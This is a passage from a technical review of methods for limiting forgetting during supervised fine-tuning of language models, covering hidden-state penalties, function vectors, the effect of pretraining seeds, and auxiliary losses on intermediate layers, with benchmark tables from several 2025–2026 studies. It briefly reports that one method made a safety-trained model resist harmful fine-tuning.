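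The experiments fine-tuned all the weights of three chat models on written mathematics solutions, then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks and six others covering science questions, general knowledge, following instructions, safety and truthfulness. Each model also received reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics after fine-tuning. In the table, "RP-SFT" stands for Rotation-Preserving SFT, and all scores are averages in percent.

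| Model | Benchmarks | Original | SFT | RP-SFT | SFT, then RL | RP-SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Others | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Others | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 27.7 | 29.0 |
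| Qwen2.5-3B | Others | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 | 44.0 | 45.5 |

After ordinary SFT, Llama improved on average on the other benchmarks, so there was no average loss to prevent. Qwen2.5-7B improved at mathematics but lost 1.4 points on the other benchmarks, and the penalty roughly halved that loss. Qwen2.5-3B lost 6.2 points on the other benchmarks, and the penalty prevented about a quarter of that loss. Ordinary SFT also made Qwen2.5-3B slightly worse at mathematics, so testing on mathematics alone would have revealed a problem.

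The penalty helped in every comparison with ordinary SFT, and the advantage remained after RL. But the gains are small, and the scores have no error ranges. RL also raised the ordinary SFT models' scores on the other benchmarks by more than the penalty had, and took Qwen2.5-7B above its original score. Some of the penalty's benefits shrank after RL. On a test of following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 64.2% to 54.5% with ordinary SFT and to 58.3% with the penalty. After RL, the two versions scored 52.8% and 54.1%.

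*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* attributes its results partly to smaller drift, because with its penalty the average hidden states stayed closest to the original model's. One of its own comparisons casts doubt on this explanation. In Qwen2.5-3B, dynamic fine-tuning, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, often moved the average hidden states further than ordinary SFT did. Yet it preserved more of the model's other abilities, scoring 43.8% on the other benchmarks against 42.8% with the penalty. Its mathematics score was lower, at 25.9% against 26.9%.

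The penalty increased computing time by only 6%, but it increased peak memory use by about 60%. Protecting many more directions made it harder for the models to learn the new task.

### Staying stable under a harmful update

Nam, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, compare the model with a damaged copy of itself instead of the pretrained model. At each training step, they add small trainable matrices $a$ to the current weights and take one step that makes the model worse at its training task:

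$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\lVert \nabla_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} \rVert}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the step. If $h_{l,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and token $t$ before this step and $h'_{l,t}$ is the one after it, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\lambda}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{l=1}^{K} \bigl\lVert h_{l,t} - h'_{l,t} \bigr\rVert^2,$$

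where $T$ is the number of output tokens and $K$ the number of layers. Training treats $h_{l,t}$ as a fixed target, and adjusts the weights so that the harmful step changes the hidden states less. The model is free to drift far from its pretrained state if the new hidden states are stable.

They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and tested them on 11 tasks in four categories. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average scores were as follows:

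| Category | Original | SFT | SFT with a penalty on output changes | Learning from the Undesirable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 37.9 | 51.5 | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Knowledge | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 73.5 |
| Reasoning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| Helpfulness | 44.0 | 44.1 | 44.9 | 45.7 |

Ordinary SFT caused little forgetting here, so there was little to prevent. The method did slightly better than SFT in all four categories for every model. Most of this benefit doesn't seem to depend on using hidden states, because the version that applies the same harmful step but penalises only changes in output probabilities came within 1 point of the method in every category.

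Nam and colleagues also report a 16.8% improvement in mathematics after training on 3,000 general instructions. The absolute gain was 6.2 points, from 37.0 with SFT to 43.2 with their method.

With $\lambda = 5$, the mathematics score was 2.7 points higher than with SFT, but with $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 1, it was 3.4 points lower than with no penalty. There is no obvious reason why a very weak penalty should do this much harm, so the scores may vary by a few points between runs, which raises some doubt about the smaller gains. Restricting the penalty to the early, middle or late layers made little difference, with mathematics scores between 53.3 and 53.6.

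The method had a much larger effect on safety training. Nam and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, then trained it for five steps on harmful answers. Those five steps raised the share of successful attacks on one set of harmful requests from 2.7% to 34.8% after ordinary safety training, but only from 2.4% to 5.8% with their method. On another set, the rates after the five steps were 55% with ordinary safety training and 10% with their method.

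The two models look almost the same in ordinary tests but behave differently in further training. This doesn't show that they refuse by different internal mechanisms, because the method trains the model to resist harmful weight changes and may simply make it slower to learn anything new. Training both versions on a harmless new task for five steps would help to check this. Each training step also took about three times as long as with SFT, or 1.7 times as long in a version that adds a vector to each layer's hidden states instead of changing the weights.

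### Whether the old function survives

Most of these studies evaluate a penalty by accuracy or by how close the hidden states stay to their pretrained values. Closeness is weak evidence that a penalty protects anything useful, because the penalty directly trains the states to stay close. The results from new linear layers in the REPINA and LDIFS experiments are better evidence, but they show only that information can still be read from the hidden states, not that the model still uses it.

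In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) came closest to protecting a function that they had identified by intervention. They gave the model prompts with several solved examples of a task, but shuffled the examples' answers so that the model usually failed. They then replaced one attention head's output at a time with its average from the unshuffled prompts. The set $H$ contains the ten heads that did most to restore the right answer. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the task's function vector, and adding it to a hidden state can make the model perform the task without any examples.

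Jiang and colleagues first tested models that had forgotten some abilities after ordinary fine-tuning. In one experiment, adding the original function vector for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, raised the score by 7.3 points on average. In another, subtracting the new task's vector raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The models therefore still had much of the old ability but no longer activated it properly.

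Their training method penalises changes in the ten heads on the new task's inputs:

$$\ell_{\text{FV}} = \sum_{j \in H} \bigl\lVert a_j^{\text{old}}(x) - a_j^{\text{new}}(x) \bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $a_j$ is the output of head $j$ at the last token. A second penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to those that the old model gives when the new task's function vector is added to one of its layers. This is the kind of circuit-aware regulariser that Rojas Nunez and colleagues later suggested.

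These are the results for Llama-2-7B-chat after training on five classification tasks in a row:

| Test | Original | LoRA fine-tuning | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks, no examples in the prompt | 49.9 | 45.8 | 49.8 |
| General tasks, with examples in the prompt | 54.4 | 27.7 | 53.2 |
| The five new tasks | – | 83.8 | 85.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning roughly halved the score when the prompt included examples, and the penalties recovered nearly all of that loss without harming the new tasks. With EWC and no added penalties, that score was 38.8. The benefit varied between training sequences and models, and the penalties sometimes did harm. In one sequence, adding them to EWC lowered performance on the new tasks by 8.8 points.

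The penalties also kept the function vectors closer to their original values. Across many models fine-tuned without them, similarity between old and new function vectors tracked forgetting well on most tests, but similarity between the last hidden states and distance between the weights did not. This suggests that a penalty may work better if it protects the components that perform a function than if it limits change in general.

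Jiang and colleagues don't repeat the intervention on the penalised models, so the stable function vectors are evidence only of similarity. They also don't compare their ten heads with ten random ones. Their main results use both penalties together, so the output penalty could account for much of the improvement.

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) tests circuits after training with an internal loss, but the loss is meant to make attention follow human explanations, not to preserve the pretrained model. In RoBERTa-base, small circuits recovered more of the full model's performance after this training than after standard fine-tuning. In BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, the training made little difference or had the opposite effect.

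No study seems to have directly tested whether penalising hidden-state changes keeps an old circuit working. Prakash and colleagues ran the original circuit alone inside fine-tuned models. Researchers could run the same test on two models that are equally accurate on the new task, one trained with the penalty and one without. If the old circuit worked better in the penalised model, and random circuits of the same size didn't, the penalty would have preserved the circuit's function as well as the hidden states.

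## When the pretrained representation decides whether a penalty helps

A penalty that holds hidden states near their pretrained values can preserve only what the model learned in pretraining. In the two-feature model, fine-tuning with this penalty gave perfect answers when the pretrained features were right, but could increase the error when one of them was flawed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this dependence in small transformers. They pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each on the same new task, with and without a penalty on layer 5.

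### A map the models never see

The models learn from statements about 5,175 cities, in a setup adapted from Park (2026), *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. Each statement gives the result of one of seven geometric tasks, such as finding the distance between two cities or the area of a triangle. For example, "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728" means two cities are 728 units apart. The city numbers are arbitrary and the text never gives these cities' coordinates, so a model has to infer the map from the relations. Each model has six layers, hidden states of 128 numbers, and fewer than 2 million weights.

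The fine-tuning task is to find the signed angle between two lines, each running from one city to another. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle. In every training example, either all four cities are in the Americas or none are. Held-out accuracy is measured on new examples of this kind, and OOD accuracy on examples that combine cities from both groups. A model that represents both groups on one shared map should be able to solve the combined examples. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time, and always giving the most common angle 10%.

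### Sorting the seeds

The seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its pretraining data. Because the data, architecture and training method are otherwise the same, comparing seeds shows how much the outcome of fine-tuning depends on what a model happened to learn in pretraining. The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but OOD accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park sorted the models into four groups:

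| Group | OOD accuracy | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Super | 40% or more | 3 |
| Good | 30–40% | 12 |
| Boundary | 20.5–30% | 47 |
| Bad | 20.5% or less | 216 |

The lowest threshold is just above the best score among models whose pretraining data never related the two groups of cities. A model's place in the table depends on its highest OOD accuracy during fine-tuning, which may be well above its final accuracy.

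Held-out accuracy was a poor indicator of these differences. Its median was 89%, even though more than three quarters of the models were in the bad group.

The pretraining seed affected out-of-distribution accuracy much more than the order of the fine-tuning data did. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the seed accounted for 74% of the variance. They also paired the starting weights of ten models with one another's data orders. Neither the weights nor the data order alone predicted the result, so a good outcome seems to depend on the combination.

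### Reading the answer before fine-tuning

The best predictor they found is a linear probe, which they call the answer readout. They gave each pretrained model prompts for the new task, stopping at the equals sign, and recorded the hidden state $h$ at that point. The probe predicts the cosine and sine of the correct angle $\theta$:

$$(\hat c, \hat s) = Wh + b, \qquad \hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(\hat s, \hat c),$$

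where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and offset, and atan2 turns the two numbers back into an angle. This avoids treating 1 degree and 359 degrees as far apart. The readout's score is the correlation between predicted and true angles on prompts that the probe was not fitted to. It shows how linearly readable the answer already is, even though none of the models can yet do the task.

The readout's correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.32 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.64 after fine-tuning with the penalty. The 27 models with the highest readout scores included 7 of the 15 good and super models, compared with the one or two expected by chance, so the readout is useful, though it missed the other eight.

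Pretraining loss had a slightly stronger overall correlation with OOD accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning (−0.41), but the 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of the best 15. The difference between the two selections could still be due to chance. Geometric summaries such as effective rank had almost no predictive value, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.16.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports a similar pattern for relations between subjects and answers. New relations generalised better after fine-tuning if they were built from answers that were linearly readable in the pretrained model. Readability may therefore matter beyond this artificial map. But Yang and Park say they haven't identified which property of a representation makes it good for fine-tuning.

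### Fixed and periodic targets

The penalty is the usual squared distance between current and target hidden states, applied only at layer 5. In the fixed form, the target always comes from the pretrained model. In the periodic form, it comes from a copy of the model saved at the start of the current training segment. Training has 48 segments of about 700 steps each.

The periodic form limits how fast the hidden states change, but not how far they can go. Suppose a hidden state moves one unit in the same direction in every segment. After 48 segments it is 48 units from where it started, so its squared distance from the fixed target is 2,304, while its squared distance from the periodic target is never more than 1.

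### The fixed penalty on four seeds

Yang and Park tested the fixed penalty on one super model, one boundary model and two bad ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, all four had an OOD accuracy between 10% and 23%. With the penalty, the super and boundary models reached 30% to 40%, while the two bad models stayed near chance.

The super model's result is a smaller improvement than it looks. Every model in that group reached at least 40% at some point during ordinary fine-tuning, then lost much of it. The penalty kept this model from losing an ability it had briefly shown, but did not take it clearly beyond its earlier peak. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning at the right moment might have worked as well, but a developer with only held-out examples would have trouble finding that moment.

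The boundary model exceeded its earlier peak, but this is only one model, and some of the gain could be chance. When the researchers fine-tuned three other boundary models with 14 different seeds each, OOD accuracy varied by 17 to 21 points. They also tried eight penalty strengths, from 0.5 to 64, and choosing the best one afterwards biases the result in the penalty's favour.

Fine-tuning also made the models worse at their pretraining tasks. For the super model, the penalty lowered the error on the distance task from 435 to 183 units, or from about 43 degrees to 18 if the map uses Park's scale of ten units per degree. The other three models forgot as much with the penalty as without it, including the boundary model, whose accuracy on the new task had improved. Penalising layer 5 leaves layer 6 and the output matrix free to change, which may be one reason the penalty did not preserve their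 pretraining performance.

In a second comparison, Yang and Park applied both forms of the penalty to two good models and one bad one, with two strengths of each. These are the OOD accuracies at the end of training:

| Training | Two good models | Bad model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25–27% | 6–9% |
| Fixed penalty | 17–28% | 6–9% |
| Periodic penalty | 31–35% | 6–9% |

No version of the penalty helped the bad model. The fixed penalty hardly helped the good models, and its stronger setting made them worse. So even a model with a useful representation may need to change it somewhat to learn the task, which the periodic penalty allows.

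### The periodic penalty on all the seeds

Yang and Park then fine-tuned all 278 models with the periodic penalty at a strength of 2. Under ordinary fine-tuning, most models had high held-out accuracy whether or not they generalised. With the penalty, held-out accuracy ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with OOD accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Models with bad representations now mostly failed on familiar examples as well as on new combinations.

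Yang and Park call this "naturalistic learning", meaning that a model learns a task only if its existing representation supports it. They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning lets models without such a representation fit the examples by reshaping the one they have. In line with this, models whose weights changed less during ordinary fine-tuning tended to generalise better, but the correlation was only −0.40.

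The penalty could be useful for testing whether a model will generalise. When models were fine-tuned with it, held-out accuracy separated those that generalise from those that don't with an AUC of 0.95, without any OOD examples. A developer choosing among several pretrained models could fine-tune each one with the penalty and discard those with low held-out accuracy.

The penalty has a clear drawback as a training method, because the highest held-out accuracy with it, 86%, was below the median without it. The correlations describe only how the models rank and don't measure how much the penalty improved them. Every model had the same penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have let some of the bad models learn more.

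### Giving a bad model a better target

The same kind of penalty did help bad models when its target was a different model. Yang and Park first continued pretraining two bad models with a penalty that pulled their layer-5 hidden states towards those of a super model, the teacher. They then fine-tuned the two models with the penalty still active. The table compares this procedure with versions that leave out or replace part of it. The last row averages four fine-tuning seeds, and the other rows are single runs.

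| Procedure | First bad model | Second bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9% | 7% |
| Penalty towards the model's own states | 9% | 10% |
| Copy the teacher, then fine-tune normally | 13% | 10% |
| Copy the teacher, then hold that state fixed | 15% | 12% |
| Copy the teacher, then use the periodic penalty | 16% | 17% |
| Copy the teacher and keep it as the target | 28% | 27% |

Copying the teacher's output probabilities instead of its hidden states left OOD accuracy at 7% in both models, even though their outputs became more like the teacher's. The useful information was therefore in the teacher's hidden states, and the bad models needed it throughout fine-tuning. A penalty towards a model's own states doesn't supply that information, so it can protect a useful representation but did not create one here.

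A separate experiment with a slightly different setup supports the view that the representation itself makes the difference. Adding each city's true coordinates to the hidden states during both pretraining and fine-tuning raised OOD accuracy from 17% to 90%, while adding the coordinates of the wrong cities left it at 17%.

Kumar and colleagues' results on animal photos fit this too. Freezing the features, which is like an extremely strong penalty, beat full fine-tuning on OOD photos when the pretrained features were good but not when they were worse.

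### Whether this extends to large language models

Yang and Park also tested Pythia language models with 160 and 410 million parameters, using the ten seeds per size from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues' *PolyPythias* (2025). They trained the models on invented facts about which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. In the OOD test, the models had to name the country a person lives in when training had included both facts but never combined them for that person.

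In the weakest 160-million-parameter model, a penalty towards its own pretrained states raised accuracy from 22.2% to between 24.4% and 29.1%. The results for two weak models with 410 million parameters depended on the layer. The ranges cover three penalty strengths:

| Penalised layer (of 24) | First weak model | Second weak model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 37.0% |
| 16 | 35.5–37.0% | 42.3–46.7% |
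| 20 | 34.4–39.1% | 31.4–36.7% |
| 22 | 38.9–41.7% | 30.8–36.1% |

So this penalty may still help a seed that does badly under ordinary fine-tuning. These models may have had useful representations that ordinary fine-tuning damaged, whereas the bad map models had little worth preserving. The second model also shows that a penalty on the wrong layer can do harm.

Seeds may matter less in larger models, but the evidence is mixed. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that larger Pythia models learned particular abilities earlier and more reliably across seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the outputs of larger Pythia models became more alike across seeds again late in pretraining, while those of the smallest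 did not. The largest models in both studies had 410 million parameters. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models still varied greatly between seeds.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and output matrix of two Qwen2.5 models 80 times each and retrained them on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group that failed and one that at least learned the answer format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format consistently at that share, but its runs split the same way when the share was smaller. A larger model may therefore avoid chance failures on one task but still have them on tasks that are rarer in its training data.

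More pretraining doesn't always make a model easier to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse after instruction tuning than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They did not see this in a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In their theoretical analysis, regularisation during fine-tuning delays the damage but lowers performance on the new task.

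The map task is also unusually well suited to keeping hidden states unchanged. The cities don't move, so a model with an accurate map can learn the new angle task without changing where it places them. Developers often use SFT to teach facts or skills that the pretrained model lacks, which requires some hidden states to change.

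## Auxiliary losses that teach intermediate layers what to represent

A penalty towards pretrained hidden states can't supply content that the pretrained model lacks. An auxiliary loss can, because the designer states what a layer should encode and training pushes the layer to encode it. This requires a label for the content on each training example, such as the English version of a question or the state of a puzzle after each move. The usual combined loss is

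$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{l \in S}\sum_{t} D\bigl(g(h_t^{(l)}),\, z_t\bigr).$$

Here $z_t$ is the content that the layers in $S$ should hold at token $t$, $g$ is a small readout network, and $D$ measures the error, for example by squared distance. In SFT, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss on the output tokens. Developers train the readout together with the model and normally discard it afterwards, so the finished model needs no extra compute to run. If the target is a vector with the same dimension as the hidden state, no readout is necessary.

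The two-feature model shows how this differs from a preservation penalty. With pretrained weights $b = (0.5, 1)$, the penalty held the weak feature at 0.5, and the model answered 2 instead of 1 at $(0, 1)$. Suppose the designer knows that the hidden state should equal $x_1 + x_2$ and uses that as the target. On the training example $(1, 0)$, the loss is then

$$(v b_1 - 1)^2 + \lambda\,(b_1 - 1)^2,$$

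so training ends with $b_1 = 1$ and $v = 1$, and the model answers correctly at $(0, 1)$. A readout with its own trainable weight couldn't guarantee this, because it could turn 0.5 into 1 by doubling it. If the flaw were in $b_2$, neither version would help, since $x_2$ is zero in the training example.

### Guiding a model through English

Language models trained mostly on English seem to handle a question in another language in three stages. The lower layers convert it into something like English, the middle layers compute an answer, and the upper layers convert the answer back. *Enhancing Non-English Capabilities of English-Centric Large Language Models* (Huo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces deep supervision fine-tuning, which adds two losses to ordinary SFT, one for each of the first two stages.

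They tried a strict and a loose version. The strict version applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer, as if it were the last one, and trains that layer to predict English text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \log P_i(x^{\text{en}} \mid x) - \log P_j(y^{\text{en}} \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the question in the other language, $x^{\text{en}}$ is its English version, and $y^{\text{en}}$ is the English answer. $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities read from a lower layer $i$ and a middle layer $j$. The loose version instead raises the cosine similarity between the hidden states for the question and its English version.

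The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B on Alpaca instructions translated into Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic. On two question-answering tests in these languages, Llama's average score rose from 24.4 with ordinary SFT to 27.9 with the strict version and 27.7 with the loose one. On four tests of language understanding, the average rose by less than 1 point.

The auxiliary losses need English text, which the ordinary SFT baseline did not include, so some of the gain may come from that text. A competing method that also trains on English text reached 26.3 on the question-answering tests with Llama. But with Gemma, that method did worse than ordinary SFT (17.6 against 20.3), while the loose version reached 23.2.

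The translation results show that an auxiliary loss can itself damage an ability. These are Llama's scores on a standard measure of translation quality, with each loss added separately:

| Added loss | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 63.1 |
| Lower layer, strict | 36.8 | 64.1 |
| Lower layer, loose | 75.6 | 82.6 |
| Middle layer, strict | 46.5 | 63.7 |
| Middle layer, loose | 74.5 | 84.0 |

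The strict loss on the lower layer nearly halved the score for translation into Chinese, probably because it pushes the model too strongly towards English. A developer who tested only question answering in Chinese would have missed this, because scores on that task improved. Among six layers tested for the second loss, layer 15 of 32 worked best. The strict version did worse at later layers, where the model may already be converting its answer back.

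As evidence of internal change, Huo and colleagues show a two-dimensional plot in which English and Chinese sentences lie closer together after training. The loose loss directly trains for roughly that result. They didn't test whether altering the English-like hidden states changed the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that later layers rely on those states.

### Predicting the state of a puzzle

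Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) ran an intervention of this kind in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*. They trained small transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes of two sizes. They call one stage fine-tuning, but the models started from scratch, so the results concern training in general rather than SFT of a pretrained language model.

The model reads a scrambled cube and writes the moves that solve it. It never sees the cube after each move, so it has to work out the current state internally. The auxiliary loss trains it to predict the colour of every square:

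$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{moves}} - \frac{\alpha}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p_i(s_{t,i}),$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is the true colour of square $i$ after $t$ moves, $p_i$ is the readout's prediction for that square, and $P$ is the number of squares. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1. The readouts use the last hidden state, so this loss affects the intermediate layers only indirectly. In another version, the model first learned to predict states from random moves, then trained on solutions.

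The table gives the share of larger cubes that the models solved within three moves of the shortest solution, averaged over five runs. The last column is for models that trained on half the data and then used the other half for RL.

| Training | Half the data | All the data | Half the data, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| States first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
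| States and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

The models in the last row trained on the same cubes and solutions as those in the first, so the state labels explain the difference. RL added 3.9 points to the models trained with state labels and 2.2 points to those trained only on moves. The gap between them was 12.6 points after RL, but 11 of those points were already there before it.

To test whether the models used the state they encoded, the researchers edited the hidden states. They removed the directions that probes had found for the current colours and added the directions for a different cube that needed different moves. Models trained to predict states switched to a good move for the new cube more often than models trained only on moves. This is good evidence that the encoded state influences their choices, but weaker evidence that they depend on it more than the move-only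 models do, because each edit relied on that model's own probes, and more accurate probes allow more accurate edits.

Gupta and colleagues also trained 41 models per cube size with different amounts of state prediction beforehand. The correlation between probe accuracy and the later gain from RL was 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the large one. Excluding the models with the lowest probe accuracy raised it to 0.94 and 0.84. The amount of earlier training could have affected both probe accuracy and the gain from RL, so the correlation doesn't prove that a better internal state made RL more effective. When a fixed amount of data was split between state prediction and solving, using an eighth of it for state prediction worked best in the longest training runs.

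A similar loss helped much less in *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026). Its small transformers, also trained from scratch, had to track a sheet of paper through one to four folds in training and five to eight in testing. With a modern method of encoding token positions, the auxiliary loss raised accuracy on the longer problems only from 65.1% to 66.7%. With an older method, it made almost no difference (2.1% against 2.6%). Nearly all of the improvement to 66.7% therefore came from the change in position encoding, although the abstract credits the loss. The loss helped more in the largest model, with 26 million parameters, where it added 8.2 points and helped in all five runs.

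### What SFT can teach without extra labels

A model may learn to encode useful content without any auxiliary loss. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each example gave a goal, a starting state and a sequence of valid actions. The text did not label actions as valid or invalid, and the main version left out the states between actions.

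After SFT, linear probes at the middle and later layers separated valid next actions from invalid ones with an F1 score near 1. The models encoded the state of the puzzle less completely. Probes could detect whether the robot's arm was empty but did poorly on which block was on top of which. Training the models to write out the state after each action made no clear difference to how well probes identified valid actions. The published probe results are all for fine-tuned models, so they don't show how much of this information SFT added.

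The models' outputs didn't always reflect what the probes could read. Models trained on random sequences of valid actions ranked every valid next action above every invalid one in about 80% of test plans. Models trained on efficient solutions from a planning program did so in only 4% to 19%. The lower figure is partly expected, because efficient solutions teach a model to prefer good actions rather than to give every valid action a high probability.

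The contrast is clearer on puzzles larger than the three to five blocks used in training. With six to ten blocks, the models trained on ordinary random sequences reached no goals, although probes could still identify which actions were valid. Models trained on efficient solutions reached 59% of goals with six blocks and 6% with ten. Planning requires more than identifying valid actions, so a model can fail every puzzle despite good probe results. Emami and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the models use the information the probes detect.

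### Choosing what to supervise

Whether an auxiliary loss helps can depend on what it teaches the model to represent. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, studied robot planning with world models, which predict how a scene will change when the robot acts. The planner tries out sequences of actions and chooses the one whose predicted hidden state is closest to that of a goal image. They trained one world model from scratch and others on top of frozen image encoders. This study also concerns training in general, not SFT of a language model.

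Leaving out averages and scaling constants, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{wm}} + \sum_k \lambda_k \left(\lVert W_k z_t - p_t^{(k)}\rVert^2 + \lVert W_k \hat z_t - p_t^{(k)}\rVert^2\right).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wm}}$ is the world model's usual loss, $z_t$ is the hidden state computed from the image, and $\hat z_t$ is the predicted one. Each $p_t^{(k)}$ is a quantity that helps determine success, such as the position of the robot's hand or an object. The same linear readout $W_k$ has to work on both hidden states because the planner compares predicted states with states computed from images.

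The table shows the success rate without the auxiliary loss and the change in percentage points when the loss covers the hand, the object or both.

| Task | No auxiliary loss | Hand | Object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 30.1% | −1.30 | −0.40 | +5.05 |
| Inserting a coffee pod | 34.0% | 0.00 | +3.90 | −0.60 |
| Pushing a block | 91.5% | +2.00 | +0.20 | +3.50 |
| Stacking cubes, frozen encoder | 32.0% | +7.10 | −7.70 | +4.20 |

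The small overall changes in the first row combine large effects in opposite directions. Supervising only the hand raised success by 5.9 points when the robot only had to move its hand, but lowered it by 8.2 points when the robot had to move a cube. Supervising only the objects did the reverse. Most results come from one training run per condition, and the size of the effect varied between runs. Five stacking models trained on both quantities, with different seeds and weights, gained between 1.35 and 11.35 points.

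Better encoding didn't reliably improve planning. When the loss covered only the objects, a probe also read the hand's position more accurately, and its typical error fell from 3.15 to 1.96 cm, but the robot did worse on the trials that depended only on its hand. With V-JEPA 2, another frozen encoder, supervising the hand cut the error in the predicted hidden state from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, but the success rate fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Hara and Suzuki tried two changes to how the planner measures distance, and neither restored the success rate.

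### Content that later layers ignore

The main objection to auxiliary losses is that a layer can carry the required content without later layers using it. In an extreme case, Sevetlidis's appended information has no effect on the output, yet a readout could still recover it perfectly. The auxiliary loss would then be zero and the task loss unchanged, so the combined loss wouldn't favour a model that uses the content over one that doesn't. Each hidden state in a language model contains thousands of numbers, which leaves plenty of room for unused content.

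Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) found a similar result in *Cosine Misleads* after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. Before answering, the model goes through several latent steps, as in COCONUT. The training loss includes a squared-error term, weighted by 0.1, that pulls the hidden state at each step towards an encoding of the relevant part of the image. They trained five variants of this method.

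At test time, they replaced the latent hidden states with zeros, added noise to them, or swapped in those from a different question. On a test of 191 questions about small details in images, accuracy changed by at most about 4 points, sometimes upwards. A probe on the last latent step predicted the correct answer 33% to 42% of the time, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common answer. A probe on the hidden state from which the model writes its answer scored 49% to 69%. Most of the information the model used to answer therefore bypassed the supervised states.

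A closer match to the target didn't mean better answers either. Across the five variants, the correlation between cosine similarity to the target and accuracy was −0.94. That correlation comes mostly from two closely related variants that divided the latent steps into stages. Both had a similarity of about 0.77 and an accuracy of 57%, while the other three had similarities of 0.46 to 0.56 and accuracies of 70% to 72%. Among those three, accuracy rose slightly with similarity, so these results don't show that a close match is generally harmful.

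Zhang and colleagues suggest that the auxiliary loss still affects the answers by changing weights that the rest of the model shares. All five variants used the loss for at least part of training, so comparing them can't show whether the loss made the model better or worse than plain SFT would have.

Even without auxiliary losses, the information that probes can read from a model's hidden states can differ from the information the model uses. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a 2026 study of models that solve Sudoku and mazes, probes could read many properties of the puzzle, but removing the directions the probes used had about as much effect as removing random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that some late hidden states in image models that count objects contained a readable count that no longer affected the answer. Patching some earlier states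 changed the answer, even though probes found little information about the count in them.

Training a model to score well on an internal measurement can make the measurement less informative, because the score can improve without the function it was meant to indicate. Intervening on the supervised content is a better test. Gupta and colleagues did this by editing the cube state, and Zhang and colleagues did it by replacing latent states. The experiments on English-like layers and robot planning didn't include such an intervention.

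### Training the use as well as the content

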